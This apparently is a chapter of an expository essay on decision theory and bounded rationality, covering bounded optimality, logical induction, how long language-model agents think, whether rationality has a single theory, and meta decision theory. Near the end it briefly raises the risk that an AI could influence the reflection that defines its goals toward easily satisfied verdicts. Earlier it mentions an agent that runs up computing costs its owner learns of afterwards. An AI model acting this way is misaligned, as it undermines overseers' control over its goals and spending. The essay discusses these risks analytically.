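These examples are relevant to Soares and Fallenstein's argument for starting with an unbounded ideal. Russell and Subramanian suspect that designs built for perfect or calculative rationality may be poor starting points for a limited machine. Limits can even help players cooperate. If two unlimited players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma for a known number of rounds, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Abraham Neyman proved that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if both players are automata with little enough memory relative to the number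 of rounds.

Finding the exact optimum for a large machine would be very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Computer scientists often treat two algorithms as equally good if their speeds differ only by a constant factor. Similarly, a program meets the weaker standard if there is some fixed number k such that, at every level of complexity above some point, its worst result on a machine k times as fast is at least as good as any other program's worst result on the original machine. The guarantee is valuable when k is small, such as 4, but it weakens as k grows and is nearly worthless when k is a billion.

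A single program can meet this standard for many kinds of deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and keeps the best answer so far. With the three rules, it first does nothing, then runs rule 1 twice, and then runs rule 3. On a machine four times as fast, it has rule 3's answer after 2.75 seconds, and at every moment it does at least as well as rule 1 followed by rule 2 on the original machine.

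### Machine, environments and utility

By construction, some program always meets the definition of bounded optimality, but the definition depends on three things from outside the agent. The first is the machine, as the table shows. The second is the set of environments and their probabilities, which makes the definition depend on a prior again. The third is the utility function, which Russell and Subramanian treat as the designer's. The agent's program may not represent it at all.

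The best program depends on which environments are in the set. If the only environment is a bet on one particular digit of π, the best program simply outputs the right digit. To rule out such programs, the set has to contain enough different problems that no program can have all the answers built in.

The regress may also recur for the designer, who has limited time to look for the best program. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that Russell's approach moves the decision from the agent to whoever designs it. Good bounded-optimal programs are generally hard to design, and if the environment can predict the designer, the designer faces the same puzzles the agent did.

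### Is this still a theory of rationality?

One may object that bounded optimality identifies the best program to install, when we asked which choice is rational. The best program for a mail sorter will sometimes misread a legible postcode because it uses a quick rule that gives better results on average. On this objection, the machine's limits excuse the mistake but don't make it the right decision.

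The philosopher Jennifer Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, defends ideal standards on other grounds. Writing mainly about belief, Carr argues that standards adjusted to our limits depend on which limits we hold fixed. For example, someone may be able to grasp their ankles from a standing backbend in the sense that their skeleton allows it and they could learn to with a few years of stretching, but not in the sense that they could do it today without falling over. Similarly, we excuse people for limited memory but not for overrating their own driving, though both may be hard to change. Carr thinks that no choice of which limits to hold fixed is privileged, and that only ideal standards avoid having to make one.

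Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, compares rational thought to rational physical action. Nobody can be required to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train. We don't posit a second kind of rational action for beings without bodies, so Thorstad sees little reason to posit a second kind of rational thought for beings without cognitive limits. Thorstad favours, but doesn't insist on, the view that there is only one kind of rationality and that what it requires depends on the thinker's limits. The relevant limits are those of the cognitive architecture, the parts of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. These include the capacity of someone's working memory, but not an inflated opinion of their driving.

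Carr thinks that ideal and limited standards are about the same thing, because they rank the possible states of belief in the same way and differ only in which states they treat as available to the thinker. That fits Russell and Subramanian's two formulas, which maximise the same V over different sets, and it greatly weakens the objection. We still have to decide what counts as program and what counts as architecture. A language model's developers can change its weights, so for them the weights are part of the program. The model can't change them during a task, so under Thorstad's test they would presumably count as architecture. The best a model can do is therefore different from the best its developers can do with the same chips.

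Observing an agent may not tell us where its limits lie. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, imagines a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but switches to the Xi'an noodles after seeing Lanzhou noodles, which they like less, on the menu. In one model, the diner has a fixed ranking but can consult it only imperfectly, so they take the obviously worse noodle dish as a hint that the Xi'an noodles are good. In another, there is no hidden ranking, and the diner's preferences are just their tendencies to answer one way or the other. The two models can share the same mathematics and predict the same choices, but the diner's preferences are consistent only in the first.

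### Prices for unproved statements

Bounded optimality leaves open how a good program should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a criterion for this that treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the statement a probability of 0.3 will buy or sell the share for 30 cents.

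A *deductive process*, such as a growing database of machine-checked theorems, adds a few proved statements each day. A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling that a computer can work out in polynomial time, which roughly means that the computation needed doesn't grow too fast as the days go by. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*. This relaxes the Dutch book test, which also counts sure-loss bets that only a logically perfect bookmaker could find.

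Many good properties follow from this one condition. The proofs usually describe a trader who would profit if the property were missing. If the price of a statement kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. So every price must eventually settle. If the reasoner kept charging 5 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7", a trader could keep buying these shares, and about one in ten would pay $1. So if no fast method can predict the digits, the price must approach 10 cents for later and later digits. A logical inductor also learns many patterns among mathematical statements long before anyone proves the individual cases, and it never settles on complete certainty about a statement that has no proof. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that does all this on an ordinary computer, given enough time.

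The guarantees depend on the deductive process and the class of traders. Allowing faster traders would make the test stricter but the reasoner slower. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, since a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm wastes resources and doesn't decide what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

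### Hypotheses that keep their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues developed a criterion for judging choices, partly inspired by logical induction. They argue that no theory could tell us the best way to spend, say, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. Their criterion therefore applies to an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and learns from the results.

In each round the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a class of *hypotheses*, for example all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward for taking it. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

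- In the long run, its estimates are not too high on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to test it by following its advice, again and again. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a known sum between 0 and 1, or bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis always recommends the sum and promises exactly that amount. Following it always earns what it promises, so the agent's estimate of its earnings must eventually be at least as high as the sum. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the estimate must also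 be at least 0.49. Similar hypotheses with higher promises raise this minimum as close to 0.5 as we like. Since the estimates can't be too high on average, the agent has to earn what it expects, which it can do only by taking the sum when it is above 0.5 and betting when it is below, apart from a vanishing share of rounds. The agent therefore learns to choose as a sensible person would, without computing the digits.

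More generally, if some option always guarantees a certain reward and the agent can easily identify it, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. This protects it from endless money pumps. It also handles a simpler version of the adversarial offer, in which one option pays ½ and the other pays 1 only if the agent's program would choose the first. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options would always have a reason to do the opposite of what it was going to do. The learning agent gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first. For similar reasons, it learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

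The criterion determines much less about the outcome when two such agents play each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round, but they can also learn to defect. The result depends on how they happen to test their hypotheses.

The best a limited agent can do is relative to the class of hypotheses it considers. An agent that covers all the programs within a given time limit needs slightly more time than that limit, so no agent can cover every program as fast as itself. Repeated testing can also destroy the agent, a risk shared by agents that try everything in order to act optimally in the end.

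### Do AI agents think for the right length of time?

Language-model agents constantly make such trade-offs, because they can usually reason for longer, open another file or run another test. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* lists runaway spending among their recurring failures. For instance, an agent monitoring a cloud service may react to an anomaly by buying more and more computing power, and its owner learns the cost afterwards.

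*MetaCtrl* (2026) defines *overthinking* as continuing to reason when the expected benefit no longer justifies the computation, and *underthinking* as stopping while it still does. According to *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026), reasoning models often do both, reasoning too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes an agent that has to replace one icon on a home page with another that is already there. The agent may spend minutes rereading the icon library and the site's structure before it changes two lines. Yin and Feng propose that an agent should first estimate how much a task requires, try the smallest plan that could work, and look further only if a check fails. In a simulator with 121 editing tasks, this method and the most reliable alternative both succeeded every time, but this method cost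 85 per cent less. It also cost 16 per cent less than a method that already adapted how much it read. In a smaller test, GPT-4o, an older model, also read more than it needed to, though to a lesser degree.

Yin and Feng measure waste against the series of steps that would have used the fewest resources and still been reliable enough, which they know because they built the tasks. But an agent that doesn't know which file matters may be right to open three. Some of what they count as waste therefore comes from not knowing the answer in advance. A fair standard would compare the agent with the best program that starts from the same information.

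*R³-Bench* (2026) gives models several problems to solve within one shared budget, so using more of it on one problem leaves less for the others. Models persistently did worse than their results on single problems suggested they could.

Reasoning about how to reason can be worth the computation it takes, despite the regress. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) added an explicit step in which the agent decides what work is worth doing next. The step improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three leading models. Agents with this step also used more of their budget, so some of the gain may come from doing more work rather than from choosing it better.

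*PORA* (2026) comes closer to Russell and Subramanian's way of judging thought. It compares a short and a long allowance for reasoning from the same point in a task, with the agent continuing under the same policy after each. It values the longer allowance by its effect on the final result and on later computation. These comparisons train a controller to judge when more reasoning is worthwhile. Shuffling the values among situations and retraining the controller lowered its success at coding by 7.9 percentage points, so the original controller had evidently learned something about particular situations and not just a good average allowance.

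Besides using time and computation, thinking for longer can also make an agent's decisions worse. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) finds that this happens with language-model agents, perhaps because a model can't easily disregard what it has just written. The classical theory assumes that it can't happen, because an agent can always ignore the result of a calculation. The paper also finds that a model's uncertainty is an unreliable guide to when it should think more. In some situations greater uncertainty meant that extra computation would help more, and in others that it would help less. The mix of these situations could differ between models even in the same environment, so a rule such as "think longer when unsure" may work for one model but not for another.

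## Is there a single correct theory of rational choice?

If "think longer when unsure" is good advice for one model and bad advice for another, good reasoning may vary too much for any general theory to capture. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo expressed a similar doubt by asking whether rationality is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a short formula, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no short formula gives an animal's fitness from its traits, because fitness depends on the animal's genes, whole body and surroundings. *Something like realism about rationality*, on Issa Rice's wiki, credits Ngo with the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that rationality is more like momentum.

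### Momentum or fitness?

Ngo listed some beliefs that seem natural to people who hold this view:

- A simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general.
- There is an ideal decision theory.
- Highly capable AI will very probably be an agent.
- Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity are basic to the theory of knowledge.
- The same evidence supports one right degree of confidence, even for reasoners with limited computing power.
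- Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that ideal reasoners with the same prior can't knowingly disagree, is relevant to people.
- Some moral reasoning is simply correct, as in mathematics.
- Idealised reflection on our values would lead to roughly the same result whatever arbitrary choices we made along the way.
- Contradictory preferences are very bad, even if they never cause any harm.

Ngo didn't say that all of these were false, but he argued that human and animal minds are messy, and that neural networks are too. An animal can thrive in a new habitat without its fitness having a simple formula. Similarly, people's ability to solve problems that evolution never prepared them for need not mean that a simple principle underlies it. Ngo also doubted that we could apply the everyday picture of a person with beliefs and goals to a vastly more intelligent being. That picture might fail only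 in extreme conditions, as Newton's physics does, or it might be as inadequate as a cave dweller's ideas about outer space.

In 2020 Ngo restated the disagreement as mainly about how much we can learn from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence about the AI systems people are worried about. He has since come to accept something close to the view he criticised.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, gave one of the best replies to his original argument. Kosoy argued that fitness does have a short definition, roughly the expected number of descendants, which biologists use to study the mathematics of evolution in general. We can expect a fairly simple theory of which shapes continents can take, even though we shouldn't expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among many. Similarly, a theory of intelligence could be fairly simple even though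 a particular brain has many accidental features, because the theory would cover all possible minds. Kosoy added that rationality is how we discover the laws of physics, so it is in a sense more fundamental than physics, and we should expect its theory to be simple too.

That last step is the weakest. Ngo pointed out that mathematics lets us analyse noughts and crosses, although mathematics is far more complicated than the game. Another critic observed that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. For example, the obvious way to multiply two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps, a more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a much more complicated one takes about n^2.4. Kosoy replied that a theory could still describe how performance depends on complexity, whether or not there is a simple best method.

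There could be a short definition of rational choice even if every good method of choosing is complicated, because a definition can be much simpler than anything that satisfies it. Russell and Subramanian's definition of the best program for a machine fits on one line, but nobody knows which program that is for chess.

### Does the theory have to be exact?

Abram Demski, who with Garrabrant described Alexei and Emmy, thinks rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, but he doesn't think this matters much. Biologists needed the theory of evolution to explain why animals are alike in so many ways, even though they can't calculate any animal's fitness exactly.

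Rohin Shah replied that people build complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be almost perfectly reliable. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python doesn't have to think about how the chip does it. Issa Rice's wiki breaks the argument into three premises: it is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build something two or more layers above it, real AI systems are at least that far above mathematical theories of embedded agents, and those theories will always be imprecise.

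The first premise is doubtful if the aim is to find faults in a system. Demski points out that a good argument for a computer system's security doesn't need an exact model of the attacker, only a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true. Kosoy gives the example of cryptography, which people practised for centuries with almost no theory. Cryptographers can now show that many protocols are safe if a few well-studied conjectures are true. Theories of choice have already been useful in this way. We don't need an exact model of a trading agent to see that an honest researcher can get $100 million from it by evidential blackmail if it follows EDT.

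In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) compares the study of agents to the study of computation. Alan Turing worked out what computers can and can't do by thinking about them, and Altair doubts that experiments contributed much to Turing's 1936 paper. Altair expects agents to have a mathematical nature too, whatever they are made of, and thinks researchers already have the facts they need to find it. Experiments on very powerful agents would also be too dangerous.

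A comment on the post objects that computation may be a rare exception, since we remember the few elegant theories that fit the world and forget the others. The comment also argues that a theory of agents should help explain people and current AI models, since both behave like agents in some ways. That seems right. Researchers can already test how well a model's choices fit a utility function, and the mixed results are relevant to whether the theory describes real agents.

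*We are confused about agency* takes a position between the two, comparing agency to life. Living things use many different mechanisms, but most carry their genetic information in DNA, and thermodynamics limits them all. Agents may likewise come in many forms that solve common problems in similar ways and face the same hard limits. The claim about limits has the strongest support. No computer of any design can solve the halting problem, whereas theorists still disagree about whether an agent should take one box or both in Newcomb's problem.

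### Are there facts about what we ought to do?

Even a simple and accurate theory of which agents succeed wouldn't settle whether anyone *ought* to choose as they do. There could also be facts about what we ought to do that are too complicated for any simple theory. *Realism and Rationality* (Garfinkel, 2019) discusses whether there are any facts about what we ought to do. *Normative realists* think there are, while *anti-realists* disagree. The main positions interpret the sentence "You ought to take one box" differently.

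| Position | What the sentence does |
|---|---|
| Realism | States a fact about what to do, if it is true |
| Error theory (anti-realist) | Tries to state such a fact, but there are none, so it is false |
| Non-cognitivism (anti-realist) | Expresses an attitude, such as approval of one-boxing, and is neither true nor false |
| Pluralism | Can be true by one standard and false by another, so we have to ask which standard the speaker means |

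Much of the work on UDT and FDT comes from the "rationalist community", an online movement devoted to better reasoning. Garfinkel noticed that many of its members call themselves anti-realists but also argue that CDT is incorrect. This puzzles him because if there are no facts about what we ought to do, no decision theory is correct. He would be just as puzzled by an atheist who eagerly followed debates about which god is real.

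One argument for realism is that when we wonder what to do, we seem to be looking for an answer and not just making one up. Anti-realism also seems to undermine itself, because if it is true, it can't be a fact that we ought to believe it. As Parfit recognised, this doesn't show that anti-realism is false.

Realists have to explain what kind of thing a fact about "ought" could be and how we could know about it. Sharon Street argues that natural selection shaped our intuitions without selecting for accuracy about such facts, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our intuitions matched them. Garfinkel is sympathetic to realism but thinks nobody has successfully answered this argument.

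Realists could avoid the mystery by identifying "ought" with some ordinary fact. For example, "you ought to do it" might just mean "it maximises the expected satisfaction of your desires". Garfinkel explains Parfit's objection with a man who cares only about pleasure and pain, and who can choose a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The torture and the chance of pleasure cancel out on average, so the lollipop makes the expected value very slightly positive. A follower of expected utility theory says he ought to accept, and someone who thinks it rational to avoid risk says he ought not to. They seem to disagree. But if "ought" meant "maximises expected satisfaction", the first claim would be trivially true and the second trivially false.

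Pluralists think ordinary talk about what we ought to do combines several standards that usually agree. A comment on Garfinkel's post compares this to the word "north". In most places a compass points roughly towards the pole, but in Greenland it can point in a very different direction. Once we know both directions, we don't need to ask which one is *really* north.

This fits many disputes about decision theory well. Garfinkel notes that the best algorithm for playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself depends on whether we imagine changing one player's algorithm or both. Everyone can agree on the payoffs in each case. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* similarly argues that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better.

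Pluralism works well for an engineer, who can say whether the task is to design one agent or a population. It helps less if someone is facing Newcomb's boxes and wants as much money as possible, since one-boxers and two-boxers both claim to be following that aim. As Fox pointed out, distinguishing different senses of "ought" doesn't tell us which one to act on. A pluralist can reply that there is nothing further to discover and the person simply has to choose, but that is hard to accept while one is still trying to decide.

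Garfinkel concludes that settling whether CDT or EDT is correct wouldn't tell a developer which designs lead to disaster, because supporters of both theories agree about how any given program will behave and how much money it will make. He gives this kind of research less than a 10 per cent chance of helping to prevent large-scale AI accidents. He is somewhat more hopeful about comparing how algorithms perform by a stated measure.

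### What to do when you don't know which theory is right

Suppose there is a correct theory, but an agent isn't sure which one it is. MacAskill (2013), in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, proposes treating this uncertainty like any other. The agent gives each theory a *credence*, its degree of confidence that the theory is correct, and weights the theory's valuations accordingly:

Value of A = P(EDT) × EU_EDT(A) + P(CDT) × EU_CDT(A)

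Adding the expected utilities from EDT and CDT makes sense because the two theories can share the same utilities and differ only in the probabilities they use. Finding a common scale is much harder for two moral theories that value different things.

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that this explains why people tend to think that the smoker with the gene should smoke but that Paul shouldn't press the button that kills psychopaths. With the numbers used earlier, CDT favours pressing by 8.9 and EDT favours not pressing by 100, so Paul should not press if his credence in EDT is above about 8 per cent. CDT favours smoking by 1 and EDT favours not smoking by 5, so the smoker should smoke if their credence in EDT is below about 17 per cent. The method therefore gives both popular answers only when the credence in EDT is between about 8 and 17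 per cent.

MacAskill's other evidence is that our judgements depend on how much is at stake according to each theory. Suppose an opaque box contains a million doses of a life-saving cure if a perfect predictor expected you to take only that box, and a transparent box contains a stick of gum. It seems obvious that you should leave the gum. Now suppose the transparent box contains a million doses instead, and the opaque box contains both the gum and another million doses if the predictor expected you to take only that box. Most of us would take both boxes. EDT still recommends taking only the opaque box, but just for the sake of the gum, whereas according to CDT, taking both saves a million more lives.

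In the discussion of MacAskill's post, Yudkowsky replied that we would take both boxes because we can't really believe the predictor is perfect. His explanation fits the arithmetic. If the gum is worth a millionth of a life, EDT recommends taking one box only if the predictor's chance of error is below about one in two trillion. An evidential theorist with even a tiny doubt about the predictor would therefore give the popular answer in both cases, even if they were certain of EDT.

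Another argument avoids this problem. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) describes a Newcomb problem with lives at stake, in which you can pay $5 for a book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct. According to EDT, buying the book and then taking one box is worse than just taking one box, and according to CDT, buying it and then taking both is worse than just taking both. Yet refusing to spend $5 to find out seems reckless. If it is, there must be some sense of "ought" in which what you ought to do depends on your uncertainty between the theories.

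### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues use this method to argue that altruists should usually follow EDT, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be correct. In their example, a transparent box contains one dose of a cure, and an opaque box contains ten doses if a 99 per cent accurate predictor expected you to take only that box. Each dose saves a life, and q is your probability that the ten doses are there.

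| | Expected lives saved under EDT | Expected lives saved under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 10q |
| Take both boxes | 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 | 10q + 1 |
| Difference | 8.8 in favour of one box | 1 in favour of both |

If you have a credence of 10 per cent in EDT, the case for one box is worth 0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88 lives and the case for both is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which narrowly favours taking both. Now suppose one other person, somewhere in the universe, faces the same problem and is certain to choose as you do. Under EDT, your choice is now evidence about two sets of boxes, so the advantage of taking one box doubles to 17.6 lives. Under CDT nothing changes, because you can't affect the other person's choice. The case for one box is now worth 1.76 lives against 0.9 for both, so you should take one.

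If your credence in EDT is only 1 per cent, eleven such people would be enough. If the correlation is so weak that your taking one box makes each of them only one percentage point more likely to do the same, you would need a little over a thousand. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, and they think it likely that enough of them will reason as you do.

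The wager depends on altruism, since someone who cares only about their own cure has no reason to consider what other people get from their boxes. It also depends on who those people are. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil twin who faces a similar problem with half as much money and gives it to a cause that undoes your charity's work. If you take one box, that is evidence that the twin will too, which halves the stakes under EDT. They think such correlations are rare, and that it would be a strange coincidence if most correlations worked against you.

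If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of you, the wager may become too powerful. On one way of comparing infinite worlds, any credence in EDT above zero is enough for the wager to work. The arguments for CDT would then make almost no difference to what an altruist should do in such cases. Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry that, under MacAskill's method, a very improbable theory could determine the decision if its stakes were enormous. MacAskill suggested that utility could be limited at this level too. That would also weaken the wager, because beyond some point more lives would add almost no utility.

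MacAskill's method also faces a regress. An agent that is unsure which decision theory is right should presumably also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty. It might give some credence to *My Favourite Theory*, the rule of following whichever decision theory it finds most probable and ignoring the rest. To weigh this rule against MacAskill's method, the agent needs a third-level theory, then a fourth-level one, and so on without end.

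In 2013 MacAskill accepted the regress but argued that it was harmless. MacAskill and colleagues later called it a major challenge and assumed that it has a solution. Robert Nozick had avoided it in 1993 by proposing that EDT and CDT both have some authority, with weights that measure how much authority each has, not how likely it is to be correct. This is a single theory, so it needs no higher-level theory. But someone still has to set the weights, and anyone who doubts Nozick's proposal faces the regress again.

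### Could we leave the question to an AI?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that we may not have to choose a decision theory before building a powerful AI. In *Indirect decision theory*, on the website Arbital, he starts with a common idea about goals. We can't write down everything we value, but we could define the utility of a possible world as the rating we would give it after an idealised process of reflection. An agent would still need a decision theory to work out which world each action leads to. Christiano therefore suggests rating the actions themselves:

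U′(a) = the rating we would give action a after idealised reflection

The AI takes the action with the highest expected U′. If reflection would convince us that one-boxing is right, one-boxing gets the higher rating. Until the AI knows what we would conclude, it takes its uncertainty about our answer into account, much as Russell's machine does with its uncertainty about what people want.

The reflection would have to be good enough to understand what each action leads to. Christiano doesn't think this is a serious problem, because the reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI it guides. He is less sure that a capable AI could be built around rating actions in this way, since "maximise expected utility" may be a useful principle for coordinating its parts. The AI also still needs a prior to estimate what we would conclude, so the difficulty of choosing one remains.

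Benson-Tilsen, in *Desiderata for decision theory*, interprets Christiano's broader approach as leaving the philosophical problems to human judgement amplified by AI. He thinks this could be enough, but that decision theory is still worth studying because the work may take a long time and be hard to speed up. He also sees a risk in defining goals by the result of a long imagined reflection. If it involves the AI or something like it, the AI might be able to influence the verdict, for instance towards judgements that are easy to satisfy.

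Soares and Fallenstein suggest a similar plan as a fallback, in which a machine works out what theory people would want. The machine would not judge for itself which theory is best, since one that starts with CDT would keep some of that theory's faults. But Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that we understand decision theory well enough to trust a machine even with this task.

Their worry is most serious for decisions that can't wait. If someone blackmails the machine while it is still working out what we would want, it has to pay or refuse now, and its best guess about our eventual answer depends on how it already reasons. People could give it a provisional rule, such as never giving in to threats, and let it revise the rule later, but they would have to choose that provisional rule themselves.
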